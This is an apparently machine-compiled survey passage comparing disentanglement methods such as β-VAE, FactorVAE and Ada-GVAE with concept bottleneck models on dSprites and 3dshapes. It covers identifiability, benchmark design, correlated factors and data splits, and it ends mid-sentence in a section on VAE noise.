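# Comparing disentanglement and concept-learning methods: datasets, protocols and what the scores show

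## What disentanglement and concept learning are, and how their methods differ

Disentanglement learning and concept learning are areas of machine learning that both aim to describe an image with a short list of meaningful variables instead of thousands of pixel values. Disentanglement methods look for the separate factors that produced the image, mostly without labels. Concept-learning methods predict attributes that people have named in advance, mostly from labelled examples. Researchers in both areas hope this list will let people see what a neural network has extracted from an image, and perhaps correct it. The two areas developed largely separately. When Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues published *Is Disentanglement All You Need?* in 2021, they knew of no earlier systematic comparison between them.

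Both fields use 3dshapes, a synthetic dataset of 480,000 images, each 64 by 64 pixels. One image shows a large red sphere on a green floor in front of a blue wall. A program drew each image from six settings: floor hue, wall hue and object hue (ten values each), scale (eight values), shape (four) and orientation (fifteen, from −30 to 30 degrees). The dataset contains one image for every combination of these settings.

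A disentanglement method trained on such images without labels turns this picture into a vector, typically of ten real numbers. In the best case, one number changes only when the object's hue changes, another only when the wall's hue changes, and so on. The numbers have no names, so a researcher has to work out that the fourth is wall hue, for instance by changing it and looking at the image the network then generates. A concept-learning method trained on labelled images gives named outputs instead, such as a probability for "red object" and one for "sphere", and usually uses them to predict a further label.

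### Factors, concepts and codes

A *factor of variation* is a variable that the image generator sets, such as object hue. A *concept* is an attribute that people name, recognise and use as a unit of explanation, such as "red" or, in a knee x-ray, "bone spur". A *latent code* is one coordinate of a network's learned vector representation of an image. In a *disentangled representation*, each factor has its own latent code or group of codes, with no code shared between factors.

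Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, say that in a disentangled representation, changing one factor while holding the others fixed should change exactly one code (or group). Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, use nearly the same definition and concede that it is simplistic. It doesn't allow for correlated factors or hierarchies of factors, so it suits synthetic images better than most realistic data.

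Both fields also use the term *bottleneck* for a narrow layer that all information must pass through between input and output. In a disentanglement method, the bottleneck is the vector of latent codes and the output is a reconstruction of the image. In a concept model, the bottleneck is the list of predicted concepts and the output is a task label, such as a bird species or a disease grade.

Factors and concepts nearly coincide in 3dshapes but differ in other datasets. The generator of dSprites, a dataset of flat white shapes, rotates each shape through a full circle, but a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so no viewer could recover the rotation setting from the picture. Bird photographs have no generator settings, only attributes such as wing colour that annotators marked. Kazhdan and colleagues conclude more generally that nobody knows the true generative process outside synthetic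 data, so annotators who label "factors" are really labelling their own perception of them, and those labels are concepts.

In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) assume that people understand only some of the generative factors. They count a learned code as interpretable if it follows one of the understood factors, without mixing in others, through a simple monotonic relation. This is stricter than disentanglement. For example, a code that carried only object size, but represented small, then large, then medium objects as its value increased, would meet the definition of disentanglement but not theirs.

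### Learning from images alone, or from pairs

Most disentanglement methods modify the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a noisy latent representation and reconstructs the image from it. An encoder maps the image $x$ to a mean and a variance for each code. The training procedure draws a vector $z$ at random from the resulting Gaussian distribution $q(z|x)$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an image. Training maximises, on average over the dataset,

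$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation rises as the reconstruction improves. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image is from a fixed prior $p(z)$, normally a set of independent standard Gaussians. If the encoder output the prior for every image, the KL term would be zero, but the decoder would receive no information about which image to reconstruct.

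β-VAE, which Higgins et al. (2017), in *Beta-VAE*, introduced, multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1. The effect, in the words of *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), is that β "constricts the effective encoding capacity" of the bottleneck. Some arithmetic shows how. Kim and Mnih split the average KL term into two parts, the mutual information between image and code plus the divergence of the overall code distribution $q(z)$ from the prior. A code vector that identified every 3dshapes image exactly would need ln 480,000 ≈ 13.1 nats of information (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). With β = 1 that costs at least 13.1 in the objective; with β = 4 it costs at least 52. Storing a factor therefore pays only if it improves the reconstruction by more than β times the information it takes up. A high β pushes the codes towards independence, and it also blurs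 the reconstructions and can drive some factors out of the code altogether.

The methods that followed try to keep the independence and avoid the blur. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, divide the average KL term more finely:

$$I(x;z) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) \;+\; \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

The middle term is the *total correlation*, which measures how strongly the codes depend on one another across the dataset and is zero when they are independent. β-TCVAE, from Chen and colleagues, multiplies only this term by β and estimates it from each training batch with a formula. FactorVAE, from Kim and Mnih, keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts γ times the total correlation, which it estimates with a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish real code vectors from vectors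 whose entries have been shuffled between images. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) writes both methods as a single objective. Since the ordinary KL term already contains the total correlation once, FactorVAE with weight γ corresponds to β-TCVAE with β = 1 + γ. DIP-VAE, from *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017), adds a penalty on the distance between $q(z)$ and the prior. Kim and Mnih warn that a low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement, because codes that carry no information about the image are also independent.

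Ada-GVAE and Ada-MLVAE, both from Locatello and colleagues, change the data as well as the objective. They train on pairs of images that share some factor values, without labels for which factors are shared or how many. For each code $i$, they compute the divergence $\delta_i$ between the encoder's distributions for the two images, and treat the code as shared if $\delta_i$ is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest divergences. They then replace the two distributions of each shared code with their average, so both images have the same distribution for that code.

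Ada-GVAE and Ada-MLVAE differ in how they average the encoder's two distributions for a shared code. Suppose the encoder gives the code mean 0 and variance 1 for one image, and mean 1 and variance 0.25 for the other. Ada-GVAE takes the arithmetic mean of each parameter, which gives mean 0.5 and variance 0.625. Ada-MLVAE multiplies the distributions, which gives the narrower one more weight and results in mean 0.8 and variance 0.2. The two methods performed similarly in the experiments of Locatello and colleagues.

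*Weak supervision* gives a method indirect information about the factors, short of labels. On the benchmarks, this information comes from the generator. Researchers draw one setting of the factors, redraw a few of them at random, and pair the two corresponding images. Someone with only photographs would have to find such pairs elsewhere, perhaps in neighbouring frames of a video.

### Learning from labels

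The standard concept-learning method is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied systematically. It is a composition, $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The network $g$ maps an image to $k$ concept values, and $f$ maps those values to the task label. Since $f$ never receives the image, a user can replace a wrong concept value with the right one and recompute the prediction, an operation known as an *intervention*. Training needs images $x_i$ with concept labels $c_i$ and task labels $y_i$. Write $L_C$ for the total error on the concepts and $L_Y$ for the error on the task. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train:

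- *Independent*: choose $g$ to minimise $\sum_i L_C(g(x_i), c_i)$ and, separately, choose $f$ to minimise $\sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)$. Here $f$ learns from the true concepts.
- *Sequential*: train $g$ in the same way and freeze it, then choose $f$ to minimise $\sum_i L_Y(f(\hat{g}(x_i)), y_i)$. Here $f$ learns from predicted concepts.
- *Joint*: choose $f$ and $g$ together to minimise $\sum_i [L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda L_C(g(x_i), c_i)]$ for some $\lambda > 0$.

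As λ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary end-to-end training that ignores the concepts, and as λ grows without limit, it becomes sequential training. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, but $f$ learns from clean labels and then receives noisy predictions, a mismatch that sequential training removes.

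Joint training improves accuracy, at least on some data. Koh and colleagues used CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 binary attributes as concepts. The task error was 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential model and 19.9% for the joint model, compared with 17.5% for a standard network with no concepts. On knee x-rays, where radiologists use the chosen concepts to grade the disease, all three bottleneck models did at least as well as the standard network.

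Concept error was about 3% under all three schemes, so better concept predictions are unlikely to explain the joint model's advantage on birds. Joint training lets $g$ adjust its concept outputs to help the task. This can cause *leakage*, in which task information reaches $f$ through the concept representation even though the concept values do not express it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that a joint model with a single concept far outperformed a predictor that knew that concept's true value.

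Several other methods alter the bottleneck or the source of the concepts. *Concept whitening* inserts a layer that decorrelates a network's activations and then rotates them until each concept's example images activate a separate axis, so the concept axes are orthogonal by construction. A *concept embedding model* (CEM) is a CBM that represents each concept by a learned vector instead of one score. The vector can give the label predictor more information than a score can, including information beyond the concept's value.

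Post-hoc concept extraction, or CME, starts from a network that already performs the task. It trains a concept predictor on the activations $\phi(x)$ of a hidden layer, using a small set of concept labels, and then trains a label predictor on the predicted concepts. Kazhdan and colleagues ran it with 500 labelled images, about 1% of the concept annotations. Using so few labels relies on the assumption that the hidden layer still contains the concepts. A network that has learned only to tell spheres from cubes may have discarded wall hue before that layer.

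Two other methods don't use concept labels. Completeness-aware concept discovery (CCD) uses the task labels to search for concepts inside a trained network. The self-explaining neural network (SENN) learns its concepts through an autoencoder, with a sparsity penalty that encourages different concepts to activate on different images. A person has to inspect the concepts either method finds and decide what, if anything, to call them. *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) calls supervision from task labels alone *implicit* and supervision from concept labels *explicit*.

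The two families differ less in architecture than in the information used to train them. Marconato and colleagues' GlanceNets, for example, have the encoder and decoder of a VAE but are trained with concept labels, as concept models are.

| Method | Image pairs | Task labels | Concept labels | Pretrained network required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, DIP-VAE | no | no | no | no |
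| Ada-GVAE, Ada-MLVAE | yes | no | no | no |
| SENN | no | yes | no | no |
| CCD | no | yes | no | yes |
| CME | no | yes | a small set | yes |
| CBM, CEM | no | yes | yes | no |
| Concept whitening | no | yes | example images for each concept | no |
| GlanceNets | no | yes | for some or all images | no |

Some concept models get more help in practice than the last column shows. For example, Koh and colleagues built $g$ for the x-ray task by fine-tuning a ResNet-18, an image classifier already trained on other pictures.

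### Why images alone are not enough

The methods in the top row of the table have a fundamental problem. Let $z$ be a random vector with $d > 1$ independent coordinates, so that its density is $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ from the range of $z$ onto itself such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, yet $\partial f_i(u) / \partial u_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere for every $i$ and $j$. This means every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$.

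Two Gaussian variables are enough to see it. Let $z_1$ stand for object hue and $z_2$ for object size, both independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$\hat{z}_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \hat{z}_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Each new variable has variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of $z_2$ and $z_1$, which is zero, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So $\hat{z}$ has the same distribution as $z$, two independent standard Gaussians. But each new variable mixes hue and size, so changing hue from 0 to 1 at constant size moves $\hat{z}_1$ by +0.71 and $\hat{z}_2$ by −0.71.

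A decoder that rotates the rotated codes back before drawing the picture produces the same images with the same frequencies. A learner that sees only images therefore has no evidence to prefer one set of codes over the other, and any representation it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one of them. The penalties of FactorVAE and β-TCVAE do not help, because the total correlation is zero for both sets. As Locatello and colleagues point out, the theorem covers not only Gaussians, which rotation leaves unchanged, but also distributions that rotation does change, such as uniform ones, though the map $f$ is then something other than a rotation.

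For β-VAE to find separate factors, something besides the image distribution must favour one set of axes. This is an *inductive bias*, a preference built into the model or its training. The usual VAE encoder has one because it outputs a variance for each code but no covariances. Suppose the images determine hue precisely, with an uncertainty (variance) of 0.01, and size only roughly, with 0.25. In the rotated description, the uncertainties of the two codes have a covariance of (0.25 − 0.01)/2 = 0.12. This encoder cannot represent that covariance, so the unrotated description fits better. If the images determined both factors equally well, the covariance would be zero and neither description would fit better. The same method can therefore separate two factors in one dataset and blend them in another, for reasons unrelated to whether people find those factors meaningful.

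Every unsupervised result therefore depends on how well a method's biases suit a particular dataset. If β-VAE scores well on 3dshapes, its biases suit the way 3dshapes varies, but the score alone gives no reason to expect the same on faces or x-rays. Locatello and colleagues accept that unsupervised disentanglement may work in practice, since real data may have structure that a well-chosen bias can exploit, but they argue that researchers should state the bias and test it. In their experiments, with more than 12,000 trained models, the random seed and the hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

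In the theorem, "entangled" means entangled relative to a particular list of factors, and people do not always care which list they get. For example, Marconato and colleagues observe that rotating a coordinate system for position gives another that people find just as intuitive. A blend of hue and size, however, is less intuitive than hue and size separately. The problem also affects models other than VAEs. Marconato and colleagues count it as a core limitation of SENN, whose task labels do not specify which attribute each concept should track.

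Training on pairs of images can rule out the rotated description. Take two images that differ in hue but share their size. In the original description, only one code changes. In the rotated description, both codes change whenever a pair differs only in hue or only in size. A method that requires some codes to stay fixed within each pair can therefore reject the rotation. In their later work on pairs, Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this result. It assumes continuous factors, a smooth and invertible generator, unlimited data, a known number of changed factors, and enough variety in which factors the pairs share to single out each one. Under those conditions, any model of the required form that matches the distribution of pairs recovers the true factors, up to their order and a rescaling (possibly non-linear) of each one. They acknowledge that the assumptions may fail in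 practice. Even when the assumptions hold, the codes come out in no particular order and without names. The usual disentanglement scores don't depend on the order, but anyone who wants to read or correct a particular code must first match codes to factors, a step known as *alignment*. An impurity score that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose also needs this step, because it takes the first learned representation to stand for the first concept, the second for the second, and so on. Concept labels fix both the axes and the names, but someone has to label the data.

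### What each field reports

In line with these aims, disentanglement papers report scores that relate factors to codes. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) sorts these scores into two groups. The first group is computed by fixing or changing one factor and measuring how the codes respond. The second starts from a table of how strongly each code relates to each factor and reduces it to one number, typically using the gap between the largest and second-largest entries. The mutual information gap (MIG) and DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) both belong to this second group. All of these scores require the true factor values, so even a method that trains without labels needs them for evaluation.

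Concept-learning papers report task accuracy, which is how well $f(g(x))$ predicts the label, and concept accuracy, which is how well $g(x)$ predicts the concepts. They rarely examine the representation further, although models with the same two accuracies can have different representations. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two CBMs on a toy dataset with three independent concepts. One passed probabilities through its bottleneck, and the other passed the raw scores from which a model computes such probabilities. Both reached the same task and concept accuracy, but the correlations between their learned concepts differed markedly.

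Neither field's usual way of scoring models carries over directly to the other. A β-VAE has no concept accuracy, because none of its codes is assigned to a named concept such as "sphere". To put a pair-trained VAE on the same scale as a CBM, Kazhdan and colleagues had to train a separate classifier, a gradient-boosted tree, to predict concept values from the VAE's codes, and that classifier needed its own concept labels.

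## Building one test for both families from synthetic images

To compare a β-VAE with a concept bottleneck model, researchers need images with both factor values and concept labels, which rules out almost all photographs. Kazhdan et al. and Espinosa Zarlenga et al. therefore each added concepts and task labels to dSprites and 3dshapes, which disentanglement researchers already used.

### What the datasets contain

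dSprites has 737,280 black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing one white shape. Five factors vary, and the dataset contains every combination of their settings (3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32). The last column of the table gives the yes-or-no concept that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made from each factor.

| Factor in dSprites | Settings | Concept equals 1 for |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | square, ellipse, heart | squares and ellipses |
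| Scale | 6 sizes, from half size to full size | the three smallest sizes |
| Rotation | 40 angles around a full circle | the first half turn |
| x position | 32 | the first 16 positions |
| y position | 32 | the first 16 positions |

3dshapes likewise contains every combination of its settings. Its four shapes are the cube, cylinder, sphere and capsule.

Three other datasets are common in disentanglement research. MPI3D shows a robot arm holding an object, Cars3D shows car models from different angles, and SmallNORB shows toys in different poses and lighting. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) lists all five among the popular datasets whose factors vary independently of one another.

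The choice of dataset has a large effect on scores. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (Jung, Lee and Hong, 2025) reports the disentanglement part of DCI, which runs from 0 to 1, for the same methods on three datasets. β-TCVAE averaged 0.61 on 3dshapes, 0.24 on MPI3D and 0.14 on Cars3D.

A dataset that contains every combination of factor values suits both disentanglement and concept-learning methods. VAEs assume independent codes, and the factors in such a dataset are independent. Methods that train on pairs need images that differ in only a few factors, and the dataset contains every such pair. Concept models need labels, which the generator's settings provide for every image without annotators or annotation errors. The researcher can also define a task label as an exact function of the concepts, so a model that predicts a wrong label from correct concepts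 has learned the wrong function.

### Turning factors into concepts and a task

Write $c_1$ to $c_5$ for the shape, scale, rotation, x and y concepts in the table. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues define eight classes, numbered 0 to 7, by the rule

$$y = \begin{cases} 2c_2 + c_4 & \text{if } c_1 = 1,\\ 4 + 2c_3 + c_5 & \text{if } c_1 = 0. \end{cases}$$

An image with concepts (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) shows a square or an ellipse in one of the three larger sizes, rotated by less than half a turn, in the first half of the x positions and the second half of the y positions. Since $c_1 = 1$, the class is 2·0 + 1 = 1. If the shape were a heart and nothing else changed, the class would be 4 + 2·1 + 0 = 6.

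Only three of the five concepts affect the class of any one image. Size and x position matter for squares and ellipses, and rotation and y position matter for hearts. Changing the example's rotation concept from 1 to 0 leaves the class at 1, so a user who corrects a wrong rotation value on a square should see no change in the prediction, however good the model is.

The rule also produces unequal classes. On the complete grid, two thirds of the images show squares or ellipses, so classes 0 to 3 each contain one sixth of the images and classes 4 to 7 each contain one twelfth. A model that always predicts "not a heart" would score 67% on the shape concept, while a constant prediction would score 50% on any of the other four, so an average accuracy over concepts combines scores with different baselines.

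Reducing every factor to a yes-or-no concept discards most of the detail. The six factors of 3dshapes become six binary concepts, so its 480,000 images share 2⁶ = 64 concept vectors, or 7,500 images per vector on average. A concept vector supplies at most ln 64 ≈ 4.2 of the 13.1 nats needed to identify an image. A VAE has to encode much of the remainder to reconstruct the image, while a CBM can ignore it. If the VAE predicts the concept vectors less well than the CBM, this may be partly because it used capacity on distinctions that the test doesn't measure.

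Some of the resulting concepts are also hard to name. In 3dshapes, the object-hue concept equals 1 for the first five of ten hues, which run roughly from red through yellow to green. People have words for red and green, but not for this half of the colour wheel. The concept "square or ellipse" has no common name either. Such labels work as classifier targets, but they fit poorly with the idea of a concept as something people recognise and use to explain.

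Kazhdan and colleagues kept the separate values. Their CBM has a group of outputs for each factor, with one output for each value. A softmax turns the scores in each group into probabilities that add up to one, so the model cannot predict that a shape is both a square and a heart. They found that this worked better than the standard CBM on datasets whose concepts have several values.

They also made the grids smaller. For dSprites they kept every second position and every fifth rotation, which left 36,864 images. For 3dshapes they kept every second value of each factor except shape, which left 14,000. Both groups of researchers report results on "dSprites" and "3dshapes", but they use different images, concepts and tasks, so their accuracies are not comparable.

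### Choices that change the result

A researcher has to decide which factors count as concepts. Suppose the task depends on wall hue but the concept list leaves it out. Kazhdan and colleagues point out that a CBM must then either predict the task badly or encode the missing information in its other concepts. An unsupervised VAE has no concept list, so the omission puts only the concept model at a disadvantage.

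The task can also favour one method over another, depending on how many concepts it uses. Kazhdan and colleagues defined three dSprites tasks that depend less and less on the exact concept values:

- predict the shape (square, ellipse or heart);
- predict whether the shape is a heart;
- predict whether exactly one of two statements is true, that the shape is a heart and that the size is among the three largest.

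For the third task, half of the hearts and half of the other shapes have the label 1, so shape cannot be inferred from the label alone. A network can solve this task without telling squares from ellipses or keeping the position. This hardly affects a CBM, which has concept labels for everything, but it does affect CME, which has to extract the concepts from a network trained only on the task. CME's concept accuracy fell from the first task to the third, which a comparison using only the first task would have missed.

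Even the choice of which settings to keep can matter. Four x positions spread across the image give the same number of concept values as four neighbouring ones, but moving between the spread-out positions changes far more pixels, which makes position easier for a VAE to learn.

Rotation in dSprites needs separate treatment because squares and ellipses are symmetric, so only the heart's angle can be determined from the image. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so one at 30 degrees could equally be at 120, 210 or 300. Two of these four angles are in the first half turn and two are in the second. An ellipse looks the same after half a turn, which always moves it into the other half.

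This limits accuracy on the rotation concept. Unless it exploits tiny pixel differences, a model can only guess the rotation of squares and ellipses, so the best accuracy it can expect is ⅓ + ⅔ × ½ = ⅔. A model that was perfect on the other four concepts would still average only about 93%. Task accuracy has no such limit, because the class rule uses rotation only for hearts. A gap between concept and task accuracy on this benchmark can therefore come from the shapes' symmetry, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model bypasses its concepts. Limiting the angles to less than a quarter turn would remove the problem, since each picture would then have only one possible angle.

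### When the factors depend on each other

Real attributes rarely vary independently. Träuble and colleagues give the example of foot length and height, which are correlated in any dataset of people, although we can imagine one changing without the other. Researchers have reproduced such dependence in synthetic data in several ways.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues remove combinations of factor values from the grid. In their datasets dSprites(λ) and 3dshapes(λ), λ is the number of links between factors. At λ = 0 the factors are independent. At λ = 1 the second factor depends on the first, so in dSprites each shape appears in only half of the sizes, chosen at random. At λ = 2 the third factor also depends on the second, and so on, up to four links in dSprites and five in 3dshapes.

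λ counts these links but doesn't fix their strength. Applied to the six sizes of dSprites, the published formula gives squares three sizes at random from the smallest four, and does the same separately for ellipses. Hearts get three from all six. In one draw, the hearts might receive the three largest sizes, which ties shape closely to size. In another draw, they might receive the three smallest, and the tie would be weak or absent. The procedure also thins out the factors that are not yet linked, by keeping every second value, so that all versions have about 32,000 images. A higher λ therefore changes which settings appear as well as how they depend on each other. Reporting the actual correlations between concepts would make results at different values of λ easier to interpret.

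Träuble and colleagues keep the whole grid but make some combinations rare. With two factors rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they draw training images with probability

$$p(c_1, c_2) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(c_1 - c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A smaller σ makes the two factors more strongly correlated. At σ = 0.7, an image with the lowest value of one factor and the highest value of the other is 0.36 times as likely as an image whose two values match. This ratio falls to 0.04 at σ = 0.4 and to about four millionths at σ = 0.2. All other factors stay independent.

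Correlated factors should hurt VAEs because a VAE's prior treats the codes as independent. A model with one code for size and another for viewing angle would therefore generate every combination of the two, including those missing from the training data. Träuble and colleagues prove that, with such a prior, a disentangled model can never optimally fit data whose true factors are correlated, while an entangled one can.

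When factors are correlated, blends of them can fit an independent prior better than the factors themselves. For example, if two Gaussian factors each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, their sum and difference, each divided by √2, have variances 1.8 and 0.2 and zero covariance. After rescaling, the sum and difference match the independent prior exactly, which the original factors do not. Without the correlation, both pairs would fit equally well.

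To test this, the researchers trained six VAE methods with six hyperparameter settings and five seeds each, giving 180 models for every combination of dataset and correlation strength, and 2,880 in all. They then computed an entanglement score for each pair of factors. They measured how much each code helps to predict each factor and ignored links between codes and factors that were weaker than a cut-off. The score is the highest cut-off at which the two factors are still connected through shared codes.

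| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3dshapes: object size and orientation | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: rotation and x position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

In 3dshapes the effect is large. Models trained with strong correlation typically had one code that followed the direction in which size and orientation increase together, and another that followed the perpendicular direction, much like the sum and difference above. In dSprites and MPI3D the increase is small, though in dSprites it is clearer when the researchers measure the links by mutual information (0.34 at σ = 0.2, compared with 0.14 without correlation).

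The usual disentanglement scores did not reveal the problem. Träuble and colleagues found no clear trend in the scores with correlation strength, whether they computed them on correlated or uncorrelated images. They attribute this partly to averaging, because 3dshapes has fifteen pairs of factors and only one was correlated. When they restricted the scores to the two correlated factors, DCI did reflect the entanglement. An overall score for a model trained on correlated data should therefore be reported with a separate score for the correlated pair.

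They tried two remedies. The less demanding one corrects a model after training. It finds the two codes that encode the correlated factors, uses a few labelled images to fit a regression from these codes to the factors, and replaces the codes with the predictions. With 100 labels, the score of the 3dshapes pair at σ = 0.2 fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. A linear regression can fail if more than two codes encode the pair, or if a factor such as colour has no natural order. For object colour and size, a small neural network with 1,000 labels reduced the score from 0.30 to 0.16.

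The other remedy is to train Ada-GVAE on pairs of images that differ in exactly one factor. These models often reached a perfect DCI score, even when the factors were strongly correlated and the pairs followed that correlation. When size changed within a pair, for example, the new size was still plausible for that orientation. This is strong evidence that such pairs help, but it covers only pairs in which a generator holds every other factor exactly fixed.

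Concept labels don't remove the problem either. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) analyses a model trained on the true values of two attributes to recover both from a noisy measurement of each. The attributes have a correlation of 0.8. The best-fitting linear model estimates the first attribute as 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other, because the second measurement helps cancel the noise. The model explains 91.9% of the variance in the training distribution, but only 87.6% once the attributes become uncorrelated.

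Forcing the two estimates to be independent lowers the explained variance to 69.8% on the training distribution and 65.0% after the shift, because independent estimates cannot match correlated attributes. Funke and colleagues instead require the codes to be independent only among images that share the same value of an attribute. That model explains 90.9% of the variance on both distributions. The example is small and linear, but it suggests that methods that decorrelate their representation, such as concept whitening, will have the same problem when the true concepts are correlated.

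Funke and colleagues propose measuring disentanglement by accuracy after the correlations change. This measure suits a comparison of the two families because it requires only predictions of the factors or concepts, whatever form the codes take. It works for both a CBM's concept outputs and the predictions of a classifier trained on VAE codes.

The test should cover the task as well as the concepts, as an experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues shows. They gave dSprites images a background colour that matched the class in 75% of cases, and trained a CBM on them. On the original images, this model predicted the concepts about as well as a CBM trained without the colours, but it predicted the class poorly, even though the concepts fully determine the class. Its concept outputs had apparently also encoded the background colour.

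### Random and held-out splits

The usual way to test a classifier, holding out a random part of the data, is very easy to pass on a complete grid. Every 3dshapes image has 51 neighbours that differ from it in just one factor (nine for each of the three hues, seven for size, three for shape and fourteen for orientation). If 80% of the images are used for training, that includes about 41 of those neighbours. In dSprites, each image has 108 neighbours, and about 86 would be in the training set. A model can therefore do well on the test images by interpolating between similar training images, without having learned how the factors combine.

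The same grid allows more demanding splits, because the researcher knows the exact settings of every image.

| Split | Example in dSprites | What is new in the test images |
|---|---|---|
| Random | every fifth image on average | only the exact combination of five settings |
| Held-out combinations | all hearts in the left half | the pairing of shape and position |
| Held-out middle values | the third of six sizes | a size between familiar ones |
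| Held-out end values | the largest size | a size beyond the familiar range |

The difficulty of these splits depends on how the researcher defined the concepts. With binary concepts, leaving out the largest dSprites size is easy for a concept model, which only has to recognise that an even larger shape is still "not small". Leaving out the third size is harder because it is next to the threshold. With one output for each value, as in the CBM of Kazhdan and colleagues, the output for a held-out size never gets a positive example in training, so the model cannot learn when to choose it. A split of this kind needs numerical concepts, such as size in pixels, and a model that predicts numbers.

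Held-out combinations work with either kind of concept, but each class needs at least one combination left in training. In the eight-class rule for dSprites, class 1 covers four concept vectors, because rotation and y position don't affect the class of squares and ellipses. If a researcher leaves out one of the four, the model can still learn class 1 from the other three. If all four are left out, the class has no training examples, so a wrong prediction can't be used to judge the quality of the concepts.

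A model can handle new combinations of factors even when its codes are entangled. Träuble and colleagues took the model with the best DCI score among those trained on 3dshapes at σ = 0.2 and gave it images whose combination of size and orientation had effectively zero probability in training. It reconstructed them well, although two of its latent dimensions still mixed size and orientation. In those dimensions, the codes for the training images formed a grid at an angle to the axes, and the codes for the new images extended that grid. The evidence is visual and comes from a handful of models, but it is enough to show that this can happen, so a benchmark has to measure disentanglement and success on new combinations separately.

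The λ and σ datasets also differ in which combinations of factor values they allow. Some methods assume only that every combination is possible, even if some are rare. Jung and colleagues rely on this assumption when they swap codes between two images and train the encoder so that the result decodes to a realistic image. Moderate correlation of the kind Träuble and colleagues use satisfies the assumption. Each link that λ adds violates it by removing some combinations altogether, so a swap can produce a combination that the training data exclude.

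The two families also tend to split data differently. If a VAE trains on the complete grid, any disentanglement score comes from images that were available in training. Holding out data for the scoring step doesn't necessarily change this. The FactorVAE score, for example, tests a simple classifier on new batches, but the encoder may have trained on the images in them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, by contrast, compute their impurity score on test data, using 80% of it to train the small networks that the score requires and 20% to evaluate them.

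An unsupervised VAE may score about the same on its training images as on new ones, since it had no labels to memorise. A CBM's concept accuracy could be far too high on its training images because it learned from their labels. A joint benchmark therefore needs one set of images that neither the encoders nor the scoring classifiers have used. If the dataset is a complete grid, the researcher has to remove those images before any training begins.

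## Why some methods do well on the standard synthetic images

The impossibility theorem implies that VAEs trained on images alone need a suitable inductive bias to score well. Two groups of researchers have traced their success on dSprites and 3dshapes to the way each factor changes the pixels. In these datasets, the factors happen to match the directions that a VAE tends to learn. When researchers removed this match, the same methods scored much worse, although a person looking at the images would still name the same factors.

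### The rotation puzzle

Rotating the codes doesn't change the images if the decoder undoes the rotation. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) proves that the VAE objective doesn't change either if the prior is rotationally symmetric, as the standard Gaussian is. Yet in trained β-VAEs, individual code dimensions often follow single factors.

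In the proof, the encoder's noise can rotate together with the codes. The usual encoder has a *diagonal posterior*, meaning it outputs no covariances, so its noise can't rotate this way. Rolínek and colleagues assume that designers chose this form mainly for convenience, which explains the "by accident" in their title.

They tested the idea by training a β-VAE whose encoder could also output covariances. On dSprites, its disentanglement score, a variant of MIG, was 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary β-VAE and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder with no noise. This is good evidence that the restriction on the encoder matters, since the method was otherwise the same.

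### How the noise picks the axes

During training, the decoder has to draw each image from codes with independent noise. Let $J_j$ be the list of pixel changes that the decoder produces per unit change in code $j$, and let $\sigma_j^2$ be the variance of the noise on that code. If the noise is small, it adds about

$$\sum_j \sigma_j^2 \,\|J_j\|^2$$

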